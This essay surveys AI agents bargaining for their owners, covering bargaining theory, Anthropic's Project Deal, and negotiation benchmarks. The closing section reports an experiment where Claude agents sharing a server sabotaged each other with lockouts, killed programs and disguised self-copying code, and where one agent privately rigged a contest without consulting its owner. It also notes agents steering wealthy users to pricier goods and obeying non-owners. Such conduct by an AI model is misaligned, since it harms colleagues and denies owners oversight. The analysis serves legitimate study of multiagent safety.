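buyer's offer = ⅔ × buyer's value + 8⅓

The developer would gain 50 by building and asks for 58⅓ not to build. The neighbour would lose 80 if the building went ahead, so she offers 61⅔, and they settle at 60. If she would lose only 70, she offers 55, which is less than the developer asks, and they make no deal. The developer then builds, gaining 50 while she loses 70, so the pair lose 20 between them even though bargaining was free.

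In this equilibrium, they trade only if her loss exceeds the developer's gain by at least 25. They miss 7/16 (about 44%) of the deals that would have helped them both. These are the less valuable deals, so they still capture 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better on average in this example, as long as either party can refuse to take part. If the price were fixed in advance at 50, neither side would have any reason to lie, but they would capture only three quarters of the gains.

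The theorem would not apply if agents could prove their owners' true figures to each other. But a developer that would settle for 50 does better with an agent that doesn't reveal this, and Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold information to get better prices. Krier suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. These could protect an owner's privacy, but they can't show that the owner told the agent the truth.

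Having more traders helps. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, studied a market with m traders on each side and found that the gap between a trader's bid and true value shrinks at least as fast as 1/m. A market in road space with many hauliers and many streets might therefore work well, but a dispute between two neighbours wouldn't benefit. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a 1991 result that two parties who expect large gains can trade efficiently if a third party, who needn't know their values, balances the budget. A city council might do this.

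Another option is to divide the right from the start. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) finds that partners who each own a share of something can sometimes reach a deal that gives all of it to whoever values it most. A partner who owns half may end up buying or selling, so exaggerating its value is as likely to hurt as to help. By the same logic, two neighbours might bargain more successfully if each controlled the noise on half of the evenings than if one controlled it on all of them. The initial division of rights can therefore affect how many good deals fail, even when both sides have plenty of money.

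### Holdouts and free riders

When a developer needs the consent of a whole neighbourhood, any one homeowner can hold out for most of the profit. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which each homeowner privately states the least they would accept and software turns the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that homeowners do best by answering honestly, because everyone receives the same price, so inflating a figure only risks losing the deal.

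That works only if no member's figure sets the price. Suppose a building would earn a developer 100, while nine homeowners would lose 5 each and a tenth would lose 30. Their losses total 75, so the building is worth 25 overall. But a single price that satisfied everyone would have to be at least 30 each, which would cost the developer 300. The tenth homeowner's figure sets that price, so she would gain by inflating it if the developer could afford more. If the software instead paid each homeowner their own figure, the total cost would be 75, but each would gain by adding a little. If all ten added 3, the total would be 105 and the deal would fail.

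Krier proposes two further remedies for holdouts. People who keep naming extreme prices would lose voting weight or pay a tax on the price they claim, so a homeowner who valued her house at $10 million to stop a project would owe tax on $10 million. And a group that vetoed a project would have to compensate everyone harmed by the veto, such as people paying higher rents. These remedies would discourage holdouts, but they would also change who holds the right, because a homeowner would have to pay to refuse. Krier says that clubs of this kind can be voluntary, but a determined holdout would have no reason to join a club with these rules, so a government would probably have to impose the rules.

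If the developer or factory already holds the right, people are tempted to understate their losses instead. Krier describes 10,000 residents whose agents instantly form a coalition and demand a single price for accepting a factory's extra emissions. The example assumes that the factory needs their permission. If it doesn't, the residents have to pay it to stop. Suppose each resident would lose 8 from the smoke, and the factory would stop for 5 from each. A resident who claims not to mind the smoke pays nothing, and still gets clean air if the others make up the difference. Agents can find all the residents quickly, but that doesn't give any resident a reason to admit what clean air is worth to them.

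### Disputes that people will not price

Some people won't name a price. A family may refuse any sum for the field where their relatives are buried and take the offer as an insult. Krier allows for this by giving agents two ways to negotiate. Money would decide commercial matters such as delivery routes, while each person would have an equal vote on community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. Yet his own example of an ugly building in a residential area uses prices. A rich developer would want money to decide, and a large group of opponents would want a vote. Krier does not say who would choose the method, so the two sides could end up fighting over which one to use.

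Krier excludes the gravest dangers from bargaining. He expects the state to prohibit acts such as releasing a pathogen, because a person who wants to do that is not looking for a deal. The state also has to enforce agents' deals, since a haulier might refuse to pay the fee it agreed to. Governments can break their promises too, because no higher authority can hold them to a contract. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would discourage this. Rival states have no court above them either, and a failed bargain between them can lead to the use of force.

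### Public agents and rules of access

If good agents are expensive, rich owners will bargain better than poor ones. Krier proposes that governments or charities provide everyone with a baseline agent, much as courts provide public defenders, or give people vouchers to choose their own, as Sweden does for schools. He thinks the cost would fall towards zero as the technology spread. The vouchers would be generous for healthcare, education and democratic decisions. They would not cover everyday disputes, such as those over garage parking or lawn ornaments, for which people would use a basic allowance of computing power that they could spend as they liked.

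A baseline agent would help someone who negotiates badly or has no time to negotiate. It would not help a neighbour who has 30 and needs 50, unless she could turn her allowance into money. The developer could also still buy a better agent. Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents a platform lends to its users may steer those users towards whatever suits the platform.

An agent also has to be able to reach the other side. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that platforms can block agents, often in secret, under laws and terms of service that predate them. In a lawsuit that Amazon brought against Perplexity over its shopping agent, they see a standard forming under which an agent needs permission from the platform as well as from its user. They propose three principles:

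- Delegation: people who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent.
- Transparency: platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should identify themselves and show who authorised them.
- Proportional restriction: platforms should limit agents only to prevent concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means.

On sites that people can use anonymously, an agent would only have to prove that someone had authorised it. To put the principles into effect in the United States, Pattison and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission treat secret blocking as a deceptive or unfair practice, and that legislators set common standards for identifying agents.

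Access rules of this kind would let agents take part in bargaining, and standard credentials would make it harder to invent residents. The proportionality principle also takes congestion into account. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating Wikipedia pages, and volunteers banned it. Pattison and colleagues regard the ban as compatible with their principles, because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers. But their proposals concern access to online services and don't include tribunals for broken deals, rules for holdouts or a way to assign starting rights. They cite early evidence that owners with weaker agents lose out. They mention Krier's baseline services, as well as credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but they do not expect an easy solution.

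None of these works reports a field trial in which personal agents settled disputes over noise, building or pollution. Krier's examples are hypothetical, and Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare as an empirical question. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, sets out a vision of a future in which agents negotiate and verify agreements for people. A first trial over an office thermostat or in a shared flat would be inexpensive. The organisers would have to know how much participants valued each outcome, perhaps by assigning them payoffs, because counting the deals that agents made would leave out the good ones they missed.

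## Markets in which some owners have better agents than others

A market for second-hand goods is an easier test for agents than a dispute over noise or fumes. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agents bought and sold employees' belongings. In some of the markets, Anthropic gave some employees a weaker agent without telling them.

A better agent can help its owner by closing a sale that a worse agent would have missed, which adds to the total gains from trade, or by getting a better price, which only takes money from the other side. Suppose the owner of an old bike would sell it for as little as $30 and a buyer would pay up to $70. Any sale between them creates $40 of gains, because the buyer values the bike $40 more than the owner does. The price determines how they split the $40. At a price of $35 the buyer gets $35 of it, and at $65 the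 seller does.

### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget, paid out afterwards as a gift card and adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers went into the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's messaging platform, in ordinary language and without a fixed procedure. Their owners could not step in or veto a deal.

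The same people took part in four markets at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. People handed over the goods in only one of the all-Opus markets, and Anthropic didn't reveal which until participants had answered a survey about all four. Because each person's belongings and instructions stayed the same across markets, the random assignment isolates the effect of the model.

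The real market worked. Agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Of the participants Anthropic asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service. Some purchases were odd, including a snowboard for a man who already owned the same model.

The mixed markets show the effect of a better agent.

| Outcome | With Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
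| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher (not statistically significant) |

The median price was $12, so an owner with Haiku lost roughly a fifth of a typical item's price on each deal. Some gaps were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and let buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35.

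These price estimates cover only the deals that agents chose to make. Anthropic points out that the estimates may overstate the effect of bargaining skill if Opus agents were also better at finding keen buyers.

The price differences are transfers, since any extra money the bike's seller got by having Opus came from the buyer. It is less clear whether the two extra deals per Opus user are also transfers. An Opus agent may have spotted trades that no other agent would have found, or it may have beaten a Haiku agent to a trade that would have happened anyway. Agents made 782 deals across the four markets, including 186 in the real market, which was all-Opus. If the other all-Opus market had about as many, the two mixed markets averaged about 205 each. So there is no sign that trade shrank when around half the agents were weaker, and the Opus users' extra deals may have come largely at the expense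 of Haiku users.

### Unequal results without complaints

Participants didn't seem to notice any of this. The survey asked them to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals averaged 4.05 for Opus agents and 4.06 for Haiku agents. These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because on this scale a deal that favours the buyer can cancel out one that favours the seller.

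A better test comes from the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. They ranked what they would have bought and sold in each, without knowing which model had done the trading. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the survey was too small to detect a modest preference. Still, the disadvantage of having Haiku was not obvious even to people who compared the results side by side.

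In an ordinary market, owners could not compare the deals that different agents would get them. Someone whose agent sells a broken bike for $38 knows the price, but not that another agent would have got $65 from the same buyer. Nobody has a reason to contest such a deal, so the market would look successful if judged by its number of disputes. To find the price difference, somebody has to run the same sale with different agents, as Anthropic did.

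The experiment has limits. The participants were volunteers who worked together, and one of them asked for an agent that wouldn't seem like a haggler. Anthropic tested only its own models, and it has a commercial interest in finding that the more expensive model is worth having. However, Anthropic notes that Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about how a model's size affects its bargaining when they studied negotiations between agents in consumer markets.

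### Whether owners can make up for a weak agent

In Project Deal, telling an agent to be aggressive made no significant difference, which suggests that owners may not be able to make up for a cheap agent with better instructions. Items from sellers who gave such instructions sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic allowed for that, the effect was around $1 and could have been chance. If anything, buyers who gave such instructions paid slightly more than others.

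A much larger experiment found that instructions can matter a lot. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release, describes a competition run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Johns Hopkins University. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, which negotiated with one another over 180,000 times. Warm agents did better than cold ones. An agent called "The Art of the Deal", instructed to win by ruthless tactics, gained little because other agents kept walking away. "Therapist 2.0", instructed to build rapport and then use what it learned to get the best possible deal, did well for both itself and the other side. The overall winner prepared for each negotiation by working out how much each issue mattered and when to walk away.

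The two experiments tested different things. Most of Anthropic's employees said in a short chat what manner they wanted their agent to take, while the competitors designed whole strategies to win. Neither experiment gives evidence that simply asking an agent to be tough helps.

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) also found, as Anthropic acknowledges, that people's demographic characteristics and their prompting affect how well their agents perform. If that holds generally, people would get different results even if they all had the same model. Good instructions are at least easy to copy. A community group could publish a set for its members, whereas each member would have to keep paying for a better model.

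### Agents that don't know what their owners like

Anthropic published a more controlled sequel, *Project Swap*, in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic check how well the agent understood their tastes.

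The agents' rankings agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic reasonably considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it leaves plenty of room for bad trades. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

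An agent that misjudges its owner's preferences can reduce the total gains from trade. Suppose Alice has a history book and would prefer a crime novel, while Bob has a crime novel and would prefer a history book. If Alice's agent wrongly predicts that she would dislike the crime novel, it turns down the swap, and both owners keep the book they like less. Bob loses as much as Alice does, though his agent made no mistake, and better haggling on either side would not help.

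Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The repetitions make this firmer evidence for the pattern than Project Deal alone. The results also suggest that an owner who wants a better price should get a better model, while a group that wants better matches may benefit more from letting the agents ask more questions.

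### Fifteen thousand simulated sales

Researchers who set each side's price limit can measure exactly the total gains from trade and how the two sides divide them. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* with five models, the newest released in 2025. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 Craigslist and Amazon listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each agent knew its own limit but not the other's. The seller posted a price, and the two agents then had up to ten rounds to agree.

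In 400 of the listings, the buyer's maximum was above the seller's minimum, so a deal could help both. The table gives the results for those listings, averaged over all opponents. The share is the part of the gains that the model kept when it made a deal.

| Model | Share as buyer | Deals made as buyer | Share as seller | Deals made as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
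| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 kept the largest share and also closed the most deals, so its hard bargaining did not lose it sales. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accommodating buyer, kept the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

If we assume that every possible deal is worth the same, we can roughly calculate from these figures where the benefit of a better agent comes from. A buyer who replaces Gemini 2.5 Flash with o3 increases their share of all the available gains from 21.0% to 46.3%. Of those 25.3 points, 11.6 come from deals the weaker agent would have missed and 13.7 come from sellers. A seller who replaces DeepSeek-V3 with o3 gains 27.9 points, of which only about 3.5 come from extra deals and 24.4 from buyers. The true contribution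 of extra deals is likely even lower, because the missed deals were probably smaller than average, since Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more of them when its buyer had little to spend.

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, compared with about twice for the other models, and then gave up 55% of its remaining margin above that minimum in each round. With a minimum of $100, it would open at $304 and then ask for about $192 and $141, stopping when the buyer accepted. Buyers who held out longer paid less, a practice economists call price discrimination, and Bergemann and colleagues regard it as the key to o3's success. o3 kept 88% of the gains when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68% when selling to another copy of itself.

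Giving everybody the best agent may not make a market fair. When DeepSeek-V3 negotiated with itself, the buyer got 48.5% of the gains, compared with 32.3% when o3 negotiated with itself. The seller names the first price in this experiment, and o3 gains more from that advantage than a weaker model does. Buyers as a group would therefore be worse off if everyone switched from DeepSeek-V3 to o3, even though each buyer would want o3 when facing a seller who had it.

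Buyers with the lowest limits also kept the smallest share of the gains when they had a weak agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 17% of the gains for the fifth of buyers who could pay least and 30% for the fifth who could pay most, because expensive goods left more room for error. o3 kept between 44% and 50% for every fifth.

In the remaining 200 listings, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so they should not have made a deal. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 agreed to sell at a loss in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. The stronger sellers mostly refused such deals. If a seller needs at least $60 for something that a buyer values at $50, a sale at $45 gains the buyer $5 and costs the seller $15, a combined loss of $10. A better agent on one side can therefore reduce total gains by pushing a weaker one into deals like this.

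### As agents improve, more depends on the split

Newer models rarely fail to agree on a price. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max bargained with one another 1,440 times in a simulated supply chain and reached agreement every time. Only three of the deals were irrational, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. A model's results depended on its opponent, so its score against one model may poorly predict its score against another.

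*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has 18 models run simulated businesses and bargain with suppliers. With honest suppliers, every model reached agreement in at least 96% of the negotiations it concluded, though the agents abandoned about a tenth of the sessions they opened in the middle of the year. The models differed much more in the prices they negotiated. Claude Opus 4.7 captured 81% of the range between the highest and lowest possible prices, and Kimi K2.6 captured 60%.

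If nearly every negotiation over a price ends in a deal, a better agent can add little to total gains, and its owner benefits almost entirely by getting a larger share. But most contracts cover more than a price. Suppose a café buys coffee beans and would pay an extra $20 a week to have them delivered before it opens, which would cost the roaster only $5. If their agents agree on a price without changing the delivery time, the café and the roaster together miss out on $15 a week. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested agents on negotiations with several such terms. The agents hardly ever ran out of time and settled in three to seven rounds on average, but even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored far below the theoretical maximum because it missed beneficial trade-offs. In contracts like these, better agents could still make both owners considerably richer.

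Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* is an open-source simulation in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. Leading models did well for the people they represented in ideal conditions, but results got worse as the market grew. The agents were also open to manipulation and favored businesses that answered quickly over those with better offers. A firm that can afford a faster agent may then win customers from one with a better product, which hurts the customers as well as the rival. Microsoft also considers it an open question whether customers' agents will be able to trade freely across such markets or whether large companies will confine them to platforms they control.

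Training can increase either the total gains from trade or an agent's share of them, depending on what the developer rewards. Bergemann and colleagues first trained small Qwen3 models to imitate examples of skilled bargaining. This roughly doubled the share of the gains that the models kept, but they closed fewer deals. After reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, the models' deal rate recovered, but they lost part of their larger share.

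A smaller model can outbargain a larger one if it has been trained to negotiate. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a mid-sized model with this training bought from a seller that ran on GPT-5.4. It kept 41% of the gains on the deals it made, while GPT-5.4 kept 18% as the buyer. A consumer group could conceivably give its members a cheap agent like this that outbargains a shop's expensive one. But the shop could train one too, and it could spread the cost over more sales.

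### When an assistant charges its owner for being rich

In the markets discussed so far, weak agents failed their owners because they lacked skill or information. A capable agent can also fail its owner by pursuing the wrong goal, as the first self-driving car did. Researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University reported in a 2026 preprint that AI assistants steered wealthier users towards more expensive products.

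This is a control problem if the more expensive product is a worse buy for the person the assistant is supposed to serve. Suppose a shopper can choose between a $30 kettle that is worth $90 to her and an $80 kettle that is worth $100. She gains $60 from the first and $20 from the second. If her assistant recommends the second because she seems well off, and she buys it, she is $40 worse off. If the kettles cost $20 and $40 to make, the seller's profit rises by $30, from $10 to $40, so the two together are $10 worse off.

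Some wealthy shoppers care more about quality. If the better kettle were worth $150 to this shopper, she would gain $70 from it and the recommendation would be right. Her assistant therefore has to ask what she wants from a kettle, because her income is a poor guide to that.

When o3 acts for a seller and charges more to buyers who will pay more, it is doing what its owner wants, and the buyer has her own agent to resist it. She has no such protection when her own agent judges how wealthy she is and pays more as a result. Paying for a more capable assistant might make this worse, since it could infer her wealth from subtler clues. The richer owner overpays in this case, which is the reverse of the usual worry about unequal agents.

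### Will agents widen the gap between owners?

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026, revised August 2026) uses its title term for differences in power and outcomes that arise from three dimensions of inequality, which are people's access to agents, the quality of those agents, and the number they have.

Availability is whether an owner can use an agent at all. The agent has to be on sale and legal where the owner lives and work in the owner's language, and the owner has to be able to afford it and understand how to use it.

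An agent's quality includes how well it reasons, how fast and reliably it works, which tools and databases it can reach, and its disposition. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and access to tools to matter most for inequality, but they add that disposition may become more important as agents increasingly deal with each other. They say an aggressive agent may suit a negotiation but not a customer service desk, though the results of the MIT competition suggest that it may not suit a negotiation either.

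Owners can also differ in how many agents they can run. Someone with fifty agents can get quotes from fifty suppliers at the same time, and a good offer from one supplier strengthens the owner's position in bargaining with another. Several less capable agents can outperform a single better one if they use different models or methods, but agents that are too alike duplicate each other's work, so each additional one contributes less. Project Deal varied only the quality of the model and gave everybody one agent, so it didn't test the effect of having more agents.

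Earlier technologies also favoured people who could afford them. Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ in two ways. An owner can give whole tasks to many agents at once, which is more like having a workforce than a better tool. Agents also compete with each other directly, so one person's agent can cause another person's loss, as happened to the seller of the bike.

There are several reasons to expect wider gaps between owners. Large firms can train agents on data that nobody else has, then use those agents to improve their services, attract more customers and collect more data. Providers tend to charge a premium for stronger reasoning and faster answers, and running many agents adds to the cost. Companies could use agents to show customers misleading prices and create false urgency on a scale that human sales staff never could. Outside the market, wealthy people could use better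 agents to get more out of hospitals, courts and government offices, or to flood a public consultation with comments. People with few alternatives are likely to depend on their agents most, so they also lose the most when an agent is unreliable or a provider withdraws it.

Gaps between owners could narrow if capable agents become cheap. A small firm could then run operations that once required a large staff, and a shopper could have an agent compare prices, flag deceptive offers and haggle. An agent that fills in forms and finds unclaimed benefits would help poorer households most, because paperwork is a heavier burden for them. Some studies of AI tools found that less experienced workers gained the most, although Sharp and colleagues doubt that this would hold for agents that do the whole job. Using agents may also take less skill over time. ChatGPT spread much faster in low- and middle-income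 countries than earlier, more technical AI tools did, partly because people could use it in ordinary language.

Overall, they expect broad access to basic agents and continued inequality in the most valuable uses. That seems plausible, and the market experiments help explain which uses might stay unequal. An agent that claims a benefit for a household is just as useful if the family next door has a better one, so a free public agent would help there even if it weren't the best available. In a negotiation, however, an agent's value depends on which agent the other side is using. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, a buyer with GPT-4.1 could expect to keep about a third of the gains against the average seller, and less against o3. A government that provided baseline agents for bargaining would have to keep upgrading them as landlords, shops and employers upgraded theirs, or the people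 who relied on them would gradually get less from each deal.

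## Agents given incompatible tasks on the same server

An agent haggling over a bike can walk away and leave its owner no worse off. This is harder for agents that share a computer, because each can change or delete what the others have built. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment that gave three equally capable agents on a shared computer tasks that could not all succeed.

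### Three agents and one program

In each run, the researchers had three copies of the same Claude model rewrite a backend, the part of an online service that runs on a server and answers users' requests. The backend was written in Python, and one agent had to convert it to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and the backend was on a fourth. Nobody told the agents about each other. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs with each model.

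A service normally runs one version of its backend, so at most one of the three owners could get what they had asked for. Each agent also had administrator rights on the shared machine and could shut the others out.

The Rust agent might install its version, later find a Go program in its place, and restore its own version, only for it to be replaced again. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, whereas an engineer might guess that a colleague had been given different orders.

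The agents then began to sabotage each other while protecting their own work. They shut down each other's programs, blocked each other's access to the machine and disguised hostile code so the others would not recognise it. The attacks grew more aggressive as the runs went on, and some of the code could copy itself.

The clash between the tasks was a cooperation problem, but the sabotage was probably a control problem as well. Someone who asks for a program in Rust is unlikely to want their agent to attack a colleague's work to get it. Anthropic compares this to asking an agent to buy shoes, where a sensible buyer knows that size and budget matter too. Some agents considered the wider effects. One copy of Mythos Preview noted that revoking the others' access could harm real colleagues, but weighed this against the risk of an endless fight that would leave the service unusable.

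### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes by what the agents did. The last column below is an inference about what each outcome would mean for the owners.

| Outcome | What the agents did | Likely result for the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | One owner gets the rewrite |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up | One owner gets the rewrite |
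| Truce | All the agents agreed to stand down, or on another way to settle | Depends on the terms |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going after four hours | Nobody has a version that lasts |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs (about 118 of 120). Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

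Agents usually reached a truce after working out that their rivals were following conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. In many of these runs, they apologized in the project's files or change history, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," and admitted that it had itself behaved badly by hiding a program. Anthropic blames the poor results of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on their repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

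The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by locking the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that greater ability doesn't reliably make agents better at settling conflicts, and that a more capable agent may use force sooner.

A lockout can do lasting damage even if the agent responsible later apologises. If it takes a booking service offline for an hour, customers who go elsewhere may not come back. A lockout can also affect the terms of a truce, because the agent that controls the server can keep it if the talks fail and so has a better fallback than the agents it has shut out.

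### Settlement by tournament

In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled the conflict by holding a tournament to see which language performed best. In one, the Rust agent wanted all the agents to agree on an objective test, and noted in its private reasoning that Rust would probably win. It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept. It also reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping" (choosing measures that suited it). The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and gave up their tasks.

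The tournament ended the dispute with less damage than a fight, but two of the three owners went without their rewrites, just as they would have after a lockout. Nobody had asked them whether they would accept a contest. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, describes this as a successful truce but a failed delegation. The number of truces is therefore a poor measure of whether agents served their owners. The agents that asked for a human to intervene also reached a truce, but they left the decision to the owners.

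Whether the losing owners would have minded depends on why they wanted their languages. Suppose each owner gains 4 from a rewrite in another owner's language, because the service gets faster. The Rust and TypeScript owners would each gain 10 from a rewrite in their own language, while the Go owner would gain 20 from Go because all its engineers know it. The total gain is then 18 for a Rust version and 28 for a Go version. Rust still wins a test of speed, because the test doesn't measure the owners' reasons for wanting their languages.

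The contest may also have given the losers worse odds than the fight. Three copies of one model might each have about a one in three chance of winning by force, or one in six if half of all fights leave nobody with a working program. If the Rust agent's test gives Rust an 80% chance and the other two languages 10% each, the Go and TypeScript agents have accepted a worse deal for their owners than fighting on. These numbers are invented, but the Rust agent did expect to win. Drawing lots would have given each owner a one in three chance without any damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests the same idea, in the form of a coin toss, for AIs whose demands clash.

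Owners who all work for one company might well prefer a performance test to a lottery, since a slow program would affect them all. They had no say in what the agents' tournament measured, but in a test of their own they could choose the measures and include how easily their staff could maintain the result.

Nothing forced the losers to keep their word, and they still had the skills to restart the fight. Perhaps they conceded because all three agents were copies of one model with the same idea of a fair test. An agent with different training might agree to a contest and ignore the result if it lost. An agent that always accepts the result would then do badly against one that accepts it only when it wins.

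In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson describes two opposite risks in training agents. Agents that learn to resist exploitation by others may hold their current goal so firmly that people find it harder to correct them. Agents that learn to work as subordinates in a team may defer too readily to a group. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this second kind of training helped make its agents defer to one another in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. For Anderson, an important open question is how readily agents will drop their own task for one a group assigns. In the tournament, the Go and TypeScript agents dropped their own tasks after losing a contest a rival had designed.

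### When to stop and consult the owner

Each agent could have told its owner about the conflict before joining a fight or a contest. Anthropic treats when an agent should check with a human as an open problem, because people want agents to work unsupervised but also to defer to a human when a situation is ambiguous. An agent that asked about every changed file would save its owner very little work.

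An agent in the experiment seems to have good reason to ask its owner a question in two situations. The first is when it is about to damage someone else's work or take away their access. If waiting for an answer does the owner 5 units of harm, and wrecking a colleague's project would do 200, the agent should ask whenever the chance that its rival is a colleague's agent is above 2.5%. The second is when it is about to give up its task, since only the owner knows what the task is worth. The agent can often do something useful while it waits. Here, it could have finished the rewrite on its own machine without installing it.

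Many models seem unlikely to ask about a conflict unless someone tells them to. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave conflicting instructions to 14 open-weight models (models anyone can download). When a model followed one of two clashing instructions, at most 2.92% of its replies flagged the conflict or hedged. They counted these replies by keyword search, which could miss some cases. The largest of the models is also probably much weaker than Mythos 5. However, the conflict was within a single agent's instructions, where it should be easier to notice than a conflict with an unknown agent elsewhere.

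An agent also has to know whose answer counts. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports that agents in a two-week trial in 2026 sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners.

Even the right owner may not be able to settle the conflict. If the owners of the Rust and Go agents both tell them to carry on, the conflict will resume with the owners' approval. Someone needs authority over the server itself. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends deciding who can change the agents' goals, who can stop them and who judges whether their work is acceptable before they share a system. A manager could do all of this within one company, but separate companies would have to write it into a contract.

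Putting one agent in charge may not help if it has no real power. In another part of Anthropic's study, groups of agents built a computer game, and naming one of them chief executive in the prompt made little difference. According to the commentary, this was because the agent couldn't cancel work, control budgets or refer unclear questions to people. The commentary also recommends not giving agents administrator rights, a restriction that would have prevented the lockouts in the language experiment.

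Stopping a group may be harder than stopping one agent. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can each be corrigible (accepting correction from people) and still be incorrigible as a group. The language experiment suggests one way this could happen. An owner who switched off the Rust agent would still have to deal with any programs it had left running, and the other two agents would carry on.

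Owners could also discover the conflict earlier. *MPAC* (2026) describes a protocol in which agents working for different people announce what they plan to change, and a coordinator warns them if their plans overlap. In one demonstration, Alice's agent was going to fix a security flaw and Bob's was going to reorganise some of the same code. Each agent separately decided that the security fix should go first. The process took around 10 to 15 messages per agent and left a record that people could check.

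That conflict was easy to settle because Bob only had to wait. Taking turns would not help three owners who want the same backend in different languages, but the warning would at least reach them before their agents had spent hours working. Which conflicts software can resolve automatically, and which need outside judgment, is an open research problem according to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026). A sensible starting rule would be to let agents decide who goes first, but have them consult the owners before agreeing to anything that would make one of the tasks impossible.

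### How realistic the conflict was

The researchers created this conflict on purpose by assigning contradictory tasks and giving every agent administrator rights. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use. The experiment can therefore show how such a conflict develops, but not how often one will happen. The commentary also points out that the results appeared in a blog post without a formal paper, appendix or code, which makes them harder to check.

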